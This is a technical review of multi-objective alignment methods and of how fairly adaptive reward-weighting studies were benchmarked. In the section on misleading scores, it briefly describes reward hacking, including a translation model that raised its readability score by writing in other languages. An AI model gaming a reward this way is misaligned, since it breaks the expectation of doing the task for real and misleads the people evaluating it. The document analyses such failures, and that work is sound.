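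Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a problem of this kind when each person's satisfaction is a linear function of a response's features. Gölz and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amounts to the Borda count when there is no limit on drift from the reference model. The Borda count picks the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. With only two possible answers, both methods always give the one that wins the vote, so neither helps the pupil.

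The two methods differ in their worst cases. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$. Nash learning matches this bound. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ once training also limits drift from the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), defend RLHF as a decent way to serve the average user. They analyse a version that clips the rewards, and concentrate on the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model writes before RLHF.

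### Putting the worst-off group first

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, trains the model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when some groups supply much less data than others. This weakness is serious because the group with the lowest reward may also have the least reliable reward model. The paper's method improves the reward estimates by learning traits that the groups share, and it beat MaxMin-RLHF in almost all of the paper's experiments.

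The max-min goal also doesn't account for group size. If only 1% of users wanted detail, the even mixture in the first example would still be optimal under this goal, and average satisfaction would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. The goal also requires comparing satisfaction between groups, but the absolute level of a learned reward is arbitrary, so adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off.

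### Different answers for different groups

A model can serve users better if it is given the groups each user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy for groups that may overlap, such as older users and experts. Their algorithm keeps a distribution over responses for each group and, for each user, mixes the distributions of that user's groups. A comparison from the user then updates all of those distributions.

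They prove that, with enough data, no group would on average much prefer any single fixed distribution to what the policy gives its members. The number of training users needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, training needs ten times as many users as it would if the group made up 10%.

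Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other people's ratings to measure satisfaction. A distortion of 1 means that a group does as well as it would under its own best fixed mixture of coffees.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Policy that uses the groups | 1.08 |
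| Same algorithm without the groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| No training, each coffee equally often | 1.12 |

The worst-off group did worse under both methods that trained on the whole population than it did with no training. In a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 with the groups and 1.36 for Nash learning. These tests involve choosing among a few fixed options, which is much easier than training a language model to write. The researchers also picked some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average. A group label still hides disagreement within the group, since not every expert wants the same answer.

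### Training a model for each weight

Finer personalisation lets each user set the weights. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), a 2024 extension of DPO, trains a separate model for each setting. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, write its loss for one pair as $-\log \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\left(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\right)$$

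Here $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, and $m$ is how much better the more helpful response scores on the second objective. $d$ measures how far training has shifted the log-probabilities towards the more helpful response, and $\beta$ again limits drift from the reference model.

If the two responses differ in helpfulness by $h$, the expected loss is lowest at $z = h$, so $\beta d = wh + (1-w)m$. The model therefore learns to rank responses by the weighted sum, and it can reach only the trade-offs that weighted sums can reach. Suppose the more helpful response leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 2 on harmlessness. With equal weights, $\beta d$ is −0.5, so training makes the less helpful response relatively more likely.

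Some pairs of objectives don't need a choice of weights. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often two objectives rank a pair of responses differently, and how strongly their scores correlate on the starting model's own responses. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, the rankings for helpfulness and correctness differed on only 3% of response pairs, and the scores had a correlation of 0.98. MODPO improved both at every weight. The rankings for helpfulness and concision differed on 77% of response pairs, and the choice of weight produced a clear trade-off between them.

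The same measurements failed on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. The correlations were above 0.8, yet no weight improved both objectives. Many of the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, and suppressing the repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. So part of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text. A developer should rule out such generation problems before offering users a setting they may not need.

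### Rewarded soups

Training a model for every possible weight is expensive. Rewarded soups, a 2023 method, trains one model per reward from the same starting point and averages their parameters. For user weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, the merged model has parameters

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

Averaging the parameters of two trained networks produces a model for a new trade-off in a few seconds, with no further training. But this isn't the same as averaging the networks' behaviour, so the merged model may not be the best one for the chosen reward weights.

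Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained MODPO models at six weights, 0.2 apart, and merged neighbouring pairs. They compared the merged models with models trained directly at the weights in between, and also tried using the nearest trained model instead of merging.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmlessness |
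|---|---|---|
| Merge the two neighbouring models | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |

The gaps are in the units of the two reward models. Merging was clearly better on harmlessness and about equal on helpfulness, although at a weight of 0.9 its helpfulness was far from the directly trained model's. This test is easier than the original method's task because it merges models with similar weights rather than the two extremes. Each model also comes from a single training run.

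*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) replaces the fixed average with small networks that determine how to combine several expert models' internal activations. An evolutionary algorithm selects the networks whose results no other candidate dominates, aiming to cover non-convex parts of the front as well.

### Giving the model the weights as input

A single model can also take the reward weights as input. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts the desired balance in the prompt. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) turns the weights into a mask on a learned prefix to the prompt. Each training step draws random weights, gives them to the model and uses them in the loss, so one run covers the whole range of trade-offs.

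After training, users can also control how far the model departs from the original. Ren and colleagues prove that multiplying every $\beta$ by $c$ should give a model whose scores are

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)s_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{c}\,s_{\text{trained}}$$

where $s$ is a model's score for a response, equivalent to its log-probability up to a constant. At $c = 2$, the result lies halfway between the original model and the trained one.

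*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO by sampling each group of rollouts for one prompt and one user's preference. Answers sampled for the commuter are then compared only with each other, so a long explanation written for the pupil can't affect their advantages.

Another approach combines models while they write. Suppose model $i$ is the optimal policy for reward $r_i$ under a KL penalty, so that $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. For weights that sum to one,

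$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. A weighted average of the models' log-probabilities therefore ranks whole responses correctly, but averaging one token at a time is only an approximation and requires running every model for every token.

*MATO* (2026) compared several such methods by moving the weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. Methods that rely on training gave smooth, evenly spread trade-offs but generally scored lower overall. Describing the weights in a prompt gave higher scores, but changing them had a much less regular effect. The paper's own method also mixes predictions according to the target weights, but it adjusts the mixture as the response develops. It found a better Pareto front than the other methods that need no training.

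### A small portfolio of models

Kim and colleagues ask how few models can serve every set of weights. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the weighted score of policy $\pi$, including any KL penalty, and $\text{opt}_w$ the best possible score for weights $w$. Their algorithm, PALM, returns a portfolio in which, for every $w$, at least one model satisfies

$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{opt}_w - \delta$$

The developer sets two tolerances, $\mu$ and $\alpha$, which bound the errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $d$ objectives, the portfolio contains at most

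$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that allows about 560 models with two objectives and 86 million with four, so the bound is far too loose for planning.

The algorithm needs far fewer models in practice because it trains a new one only when it can't prove that the existing ones suffice. For the model that can give the full explanation or the bare answer, the best weighted score is 1 when all the weight is on detail and 0.5 at equal weights. The best score is a convex function of the weights, so with 0.75 of the weight on detail it can be at most the average of those two scores, 0.75. Always giving the full explanation already scores 0.75, so the algorithm doesn't train a new model for that weighting. It finally removes redundant models, which here leaves one that always explains and one that never does. That portfolio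 is perfect by this measure, but it includes no model that compromises between the two.

Kim and colleagues ran four tests. The gap is the largest shortfall on any test weight, compared with a policy optimised for that weight.

| Objectives | Policies optimised | Portfolio size | Worst gap with PALM | Worst gap with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, helpfulness | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
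| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Four reward scores | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

Three to six models were therefore enough to keep the gaps small, though the percentages aren't comparable between tasks because each task's scores have a different zero point. The second and third tests combined existing models' predictions without new training. The evenly spaced portfolios also optimised only as many policies as they kept, while PALM optimised more and pruned them. When Kim and colleagues gave evenly spaced weights the same search and pruning on the first task, the worst gap was 3.3%, against 2.2% for PALM on the same two sets of runs. Some of PALM's advantage therefore comes from trying more models.

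The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for each set of weights. Any shortfall adds to the error. It also assumes that the scores are bounded, that the best weighted score is never negative, and that a weighted sum of the chosen rewards describes what a user wants. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because no weighted sum describes the preferences of someone who cares about whichever of two qualities is weaker.

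### Learning what people want

Few people can say what weight they put on brevity, and even carefully chosen weights may not produce the behaviour they expect. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave nearly the same answer to an ethical question as weights of 0 and 1, while 0.70 and 0.30 gave a very different one. With a portfolio of models, people can compare a few responses and pick the model they like, which is probably easier than choosing weights.

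Other methods infer each person's weights from comparisons. Suppose a user gives detail a weight of 0.75 and brevity 0.25. The full explanation scores 0.75 and the bare answer 0.25, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the user will choose the explanation 62% of the time. With choices this noisy, it takes about 70 comparisons to distinguish this user reliably from one with equal weights. More consistent users need fewer comparisons. Preferences can change over time, though, and a pupil who wants the working during revision may want just the number when short of time.

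People may also misreport their preferences to influence a shared model. Suppose five raters want weights on brevity of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the developer uses the average, 0.5. The last rater can raise the average to 0.56 by claiming to want 1.0, but the median would stay at 0.5. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a method that is approximately strategyproof because it estimates preferences and takes a median. A drawback of the median is that when 60% of people want one thing and 40% another, it gives the majority what it wants.

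Even honest raters can skew a model if they don't represent its users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors creates an implicit rule for combining preferences, which may not match society's. If 70% of the raters want detail but only 40% of users do, the pooled model will favour detail. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging puts minorities at a disadvantage even when the raters are representative, and recommends keeping minority preferences separate when training the reward model. Training a separate model for each group makes the mix of raters matter less, as long as every group has enough raters and they are typical of it.

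### Limits outside the user's control

Tsoi and Dönmez warn that users can get less safe answers by turning up a helpfulness setting. In their models, average harmlessness fell as the weight on helpfulness rose. Letting people choose between brevity and detail poses little risk, but a person asking for help with a weapon shouldn't be able to set the weight on safety to zero.

A developer can leave safety out of the adjustable weights and train every model under the same gate or constraint. Safety is easiest to check with a portfolio, because the developer can test each of the few models before release. With rewarded soups, two models may each meet a limit while their average breaks it. A model that takes weights as input needs testing across the whole range of weights it accepts.

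The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues has one such limit built in. It keeps each user's distribution over responses within a set KL distance of the reference model's. This limits personalisation, but it makes the answers safe only if the reference model is safe and the distance is small. Someone also has to choose the limit, and people disagree about how cautious a model should be, just as they disagree about how long its answers should be. Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a governance question and would leave it to the people affected.

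## Do adaptive weights beat well-chosen fixed ones?

Once people have agreed on a trade-off, a developer still has to train a model that achieves it. The developer can try several sets of fixed weights and keep the best, or use an algorithm that changes the weights, or the scale of the rewards, during training. Most papers on such algorithms compare them with equal weights, so it remains unclear whether well-chosen fixed weights would do just as well.

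### What the studies compared

| Method | Model sizes | Rewards | Fixed weightings tried | Training runs per result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | 1.5B, 3B | 2 | Equal | No repeats reported | 0.08 to 1.04 points on tool calling |
| Gradient-based weights | 7B, 8B | 2 or 3 | Three | No repeats reported | 22% fewer tokens at equal accuracy |
| GDPO | 1.5B to 7B | 2 or 3 | Equal, plus three lower weights on length for one model | Five for tool calling | 1.7 and 2.6 points on tool calling |
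| CorrGRPO | 0.5B to 8B | 7 for coding | One, set by hand | One score per setting | 0.8 to 4.2 points, averaged over four coding benchmarks |
| COVER | 1.5B, 1.7B, 7B | 2 or 3 | Equal, plus three others on one dataset | Three for the main tables | 7.7 points of accuracy at the best of six targets, with a loss of conciseness |

GDPO and CorrGRPO change the normalisation rather than the priority weights. They improve on GRPO with the same weights, but different weights might have improved GRPO too.

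The gains come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable, and some are very small. The smallest gain that He and colleagues report for SAW is 0.08 points, on the 3-billion-parameter model. That is about three of the benchmark's 3,331 test cases, and a second training run could well have changed the score by more.

Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with equal weights, and its final accuracy on MATH-500 varied widely, averaging 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.21. COVER's steadiest setting averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With three runs each, the gap between the averages is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The smaller spread may be the more useful result, if it holds up with more runs.

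### Where the results disagree

Three studies compared GDPO with GRPO, and they don't agree on whether it helps:

| Test | Model size | GDPO's lead over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, version 3 of the Berkeley benchmark | 1.5B | +2.6 |
| | 3B | +1.7 |
| Tool calling, version 4 of the Berkeley benchmark | 1.5B | +1.3 |
| | 3B | −0.7 |
| Coding, average of four benchmarks | 0.5B | 0.0 |
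| | 1.5B | −0.2 |
| | 3B | +0.1 |
| | 7B | +1.6 |

The version 3 results come from Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO. The version 4 results come from He and colleagues. The coding results come from Hu, Jing and colleagues, who used GDPO as a baseline for CorrGRPO.

Both tool-calling studies used the same training data and Qwen2.5 models, but their tests seem to measure different things. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% in Liu and colleagues' test and 31.3% in He and colleagues'. Training with GRPO raised the score by 12.3 points in the first test and 1.3 in the second. The untrained model rarely produced the required format, so learning the format may account for much of the improvement in the first test. If the second test depends less on format, GDPO has less room to show an advantage there.

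The two studies also average differently. Liu and colleagues give the benchmark's three categories equal weight, while He and colleagues' overall score comes close to counting every test case equally. This difference doesn't explain the reversal, because GDPO still trails GRPO by 0.6 points in He and colleagues' results for the larger model when the three categories are weighted equally. The reversal could be due to chance, since a gap of that size is within the normal variation of a benchmark with a few thousand questions. On tool calling, Liu and colleagues' five training runs are stronger evidence, at least for the version of the benchmark they used.

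Gradient-based weights have a similar problem. Lu and colleagues found that these weights shortened Qwen3-8B's answers without reducing accuracy. But when Lu and Jiang later used the method on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, the results were almost the same as with equal weights. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 0.361 with gradient-based weights and 0.359 with equal weights, and responses averaged 112 and 113 tokens. The method may help only models that can shorten their answers without losing useful reasoning.

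PAMA, the method of He and Maghsudi, did worst in later tests. On Qwen3-8B with GRPO, Lu and colleagues measured 36% accuracy for PAMA and about 83% for fixed weights. The model trained with PAMA gave answers averaging 1,936 tokens, close to the 2,048 limit. In Lu and Jiang's work, the Qwen3-8B base model started at 31% accuracy with answers of about 1,900 tokens, so PAMA seems to have barely changed the model. Two small base models also failed to learn mathematics with PAMA in that study.

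These two failures aren't independent, because Yining Lu and Meng Jiang worked on both papers. Lu and colleagues also had to write their own version of PAMA, since its code wasn't public, and a missing detail could have made it fail. But PAMA may also suit these tasks badly. It reinforces only responses that are above average on every objective, and the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model initially got only about 2% of its answers right. Low initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because PAMA also hardly changed the instruction-tuned version, which began at 48%. He and Maghsudi's own tests all rewarded longer text, whereas these rewarded shorter text.

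### Were the fixed weights well chosen?

In the MATH-500 experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Lu and Jiang, a response earned 0 or 1 for each of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. If accuracy has weight $w$ and the other two share $1-w$, a correct answer that is long and unclear scores $w$, while a wrong answer that is short and clear scores $1-w$. So $w$ must be above 0.5 for every correct answer to outrank every wrong one.

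Neither study tried a fixed weight that high. Lu and colleagues' "accuracy-focused" setting used exactly 0.5, which makes those two answers tie. Lu and Jiang used equal weights, which give the wrong answer a total reward of 0.67 and the correct one 0.33. A developer who cared about accuracy would probably have tried 0.6 or 0.8 first.

COVER's best setting on MATH-500 ended with 74% of the weight on accuracy, and it isn't known whether a fixed 74% would do as well. COVER reached an accuracy of 0.44 with 189 tokens, which falls between the results for equal weights and for training on accuracy alone, so a fixed weight of 74% could plausibly give a similar result. It might do better, because it would put most of the weight on accuracy from the first step, whereas COVER starts with equal weights and lets the model learn to write short answers first.

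Lu and Jiang did try unequal fixed weights on IFEval, the instruction-following dataset:

| Weights on helpfulness, constraint following, conciseness | Helpfulness | Constraint following |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 (COVER's average) | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 |

None of the fixed weightings tested beat equal weights on constraint following, but none put much more weight on it, and two put less. The paper does not compare COVER with a weighting such as 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, which is the obvious comparison. COVER beats a run fixed at its own average weights by about 2.4 standard errors on constraint following, but it scores lower on helpfulness, so neither model is better on every measure.

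The new methods also got more tuning. Lu and colleagues list three learning rates, four kinds of learning-rate schedule, three values of the constant $\mu$ and two clipping ranges for gradient-based weights, but three settings for the fixed weights. Lu and Jiang tried six accuracy targets for COVER but list a single configuration for most of the methods they compared it with. One of those, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, collapsed to one-token responses on IFEval, which suggests it needed more tuning.

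Ordinary training settings can matter more than the weights. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with REINFORCE under two sets of conditions, so their results allow a direct comparison:

| Weights | Learning rate and clipping | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Constant rate, normal clipping | 78.9% | 837 | 0.977 |
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Falling rate, almost no clipping | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
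| Gradient-based | Falling rate, almost no clipping | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |

Under the second set of conditions, gradient-based weights improved all three results. But just returning to a constant learning rate and normal clipping shortened the answers far more and made them much clearer, though accuracy was 1.3 points lower than in the adaptive run. The first row is the fastest of three runs, so it may slightly overstate how well the fixed weights did.

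COVER's clearest success has a similar explanation. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with REINFORCE, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak under equal weights but only 0.04 under COVER, which finished at 0.65. With GRPO, equal weights no longer caused a decline on that model, and both methods finished at 0.62. At the settings Lu and Jiang used, COVER did no better than equal weights on any model they trained with GRPO.

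### The precedent from multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network for several tasks had this argument a few years earlier. They usually reported that their many algorithms for balancing tasks, including MGDA, GradNorm and Nash-MTL, beat a weighted sum of the losses, but two papers from 2022 disputed that.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added up the losses without weights. With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, this sum matched or beat specialised multi-task algorithms on common supervised and reinforcement-learning tasks. They suggest that many of these algorithms act partly as regularisers, which would explain why ordinary regularisation could replace them.

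In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran large experiments on language and vision tasks, varying the fixed weights to trace out the available trade-offs. The specialised multi-task algorithms achieved no result that a fixed weighted average of the losses couldn't match. Some of them reached a different point on the same trade-off curve, which can look like an improvement if the only baseline is equal weights.

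*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, the main theoretical reply to the 2022 results, proved that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions when a small linear network has too little capacity for all its tasks. Those results therefore can't hold for every network. It is unknown whether large language models ever lack capacity in this way.

Adaptive weights could also help more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because a language model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own responses, while a supervised network sees the same examples whatever the loss weights are. If the model stops writing long solutions early in training, it may never sample the ones that would have taught it to reason better, and changing the reward weights at the right moment could prevent that. This argument is reasonable, but experiments so far haven't shown whether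 any gains come from this effect or simply from correcting poor initial weights.

Finding good fixed weights can also take many training runs. With five candidate values for each weight relative to the first, a full grid takes 5 runs for two rewards, 25 for three and 15,625 for the seven rewards in *CorrGRPO*. Nobody needs to search the whole grid, since random search and experience narrow it down quickly. Still, adaptive weights could be useful if they get close to the best fixed weights in one run, even if they never beat them. Few papers argue this, although it seems easier to defend than the claim that adaptive weights reach better trade-offs.

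### Scores that can mislead

Moving the reference point can reverse a ranking by hypervolume. For helpfulness and constraint following in the IFEval table, the run with fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 covers an area of 0.993 × 0.612 = 0.61 when measured from (0, 0), compared with 0.52 for COVER. Measured from (0.5, 0.6), the fixed run covers 0.006, compared with 0.026 for COVER. Small gains in constraint following count for far more with the second reference point because every model is already close to 0.6.

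Averaging over a Pareto front is also flawed because finding more good models can lower the average. Suppose one method finds models at (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9), and another finds only the one at (0.7, 0.7). The first method offers the same model as the second, plus two more choices, yet its average of (0.67, 0.63) is worse on both objectives.

The fronts that Lu and colleagues average in this way are made of checkpoints saved during training, and adding checkpoints can only expand a front. If the same test set is used to select the checkpoints and to score them, some will reach the front because they scored well by chance. Lu and Jiang judge COVER by how far accuracy drops from its peak, which has the same bias. Even if accuracy is flat, the highest of 60 noisy measurements will be above the final average.

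Pooling models of different sizes makes a front harder to interpret. *CorrGRPO* combines models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in its front for coding. The smallest has the highest efficiency score because 68% of its working programs ran faster than the reference solutions. But it solved only 9 of the 228 problems, compared with 55 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so that end of the front is based on at most nine programs. A developer who wanted faster code wouldn't switch to a model that almost never produces working code.

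Using one AI judge for both training and testing, as in SAW's summarisation experiment, can hide reward hacking. Suppose the judge overrates confident wording. A method that trains the model to use such wording sooner will get a higher test score, even if the summaries are no better. A separate judge can reveal the problem. One did so for Ichihara and colleagues' translation model, which had raised its readability score by writing in other languages.

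Fixed rules don't avoid the problem if they reward the wrong thing. On IFEval, the run with fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 scored 0.957 for conciseness, and COVER scored 0.890. But the helpfulness reward counts words up to 150, and the fixed run's helpfulness score of 0.993 means nearly all its responses were at least about that long. Many of COVER's responses were shorter. The fixed run still scored higher for conciseness because that reward compares each response with the same run's earlier average.

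### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same computing budget, including the runs used for tuning. On He and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, a step with gradient-based weights took 2.9 times as long as an ordinary GRPO step. A developer could use that time to train with nearly three sets of fixed weights. Tuning should also cover the learning rate, clipping, the KL penalty and the choice between raw and separately normalised rewards, for both fixed and adaptive weights.

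An experimenter can take three baselines from the adaptive run. The first fixes the weights at their final values from the start of training, which for COVER would mean testing 74%. The second fixes them at their average over training. The third records the whole sequence of weights and replays it in a new run that takes no measurements. If the replay does as well as the adaptive run, a schedule planned in advance would have been enough. If it does worse, responding to the current run probably helps.

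The test should also include simple alternatives. Wang, Chen and colleagues cut off their untrained model's answers at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens to compare its accuracy with that of the trained models at different lengths. Any method for shortening answers should do better than cutting them off this way.

The number of training runs depends on how much they vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

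$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In Lu and Jiang's small-model experiments, $\sigma$ for accuracy was often about 0.035. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would then take 8 runs per method, and a difference of 0.02 would take 49. Three runs are enough only for a difference of about 0.08, roughly the size of COVER's best gain. The formula is slightly optimistic for so few runs.

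The test should include at least three objectives. Ideally, two would overlap, one would saturate early, and one would come from a noisy reward model, because the adaptive methods differ most in how they handle those cases. The test should also include more than one model family, because a method tested only on models prone to interference, such as the small Qwen2.5 models, could look much more useful than it is.

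Experimenters should state the desired trade-off before they see any results, for example the highest accuracy with responses averaging at most 200 tokens. Otherwise, a method can win by writing longer answers. In Lu and Jiang's comparison of ten methods, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and the Lagrangian method were slightly more accurate than COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long.

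People should make the final comparison on new prompts, without knowing which method produced which response. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes nearly 800 comparisons. These comparisons should cover several training runs of each method, because 800 judgments of one pair of models would show only which of those two models people prefer.
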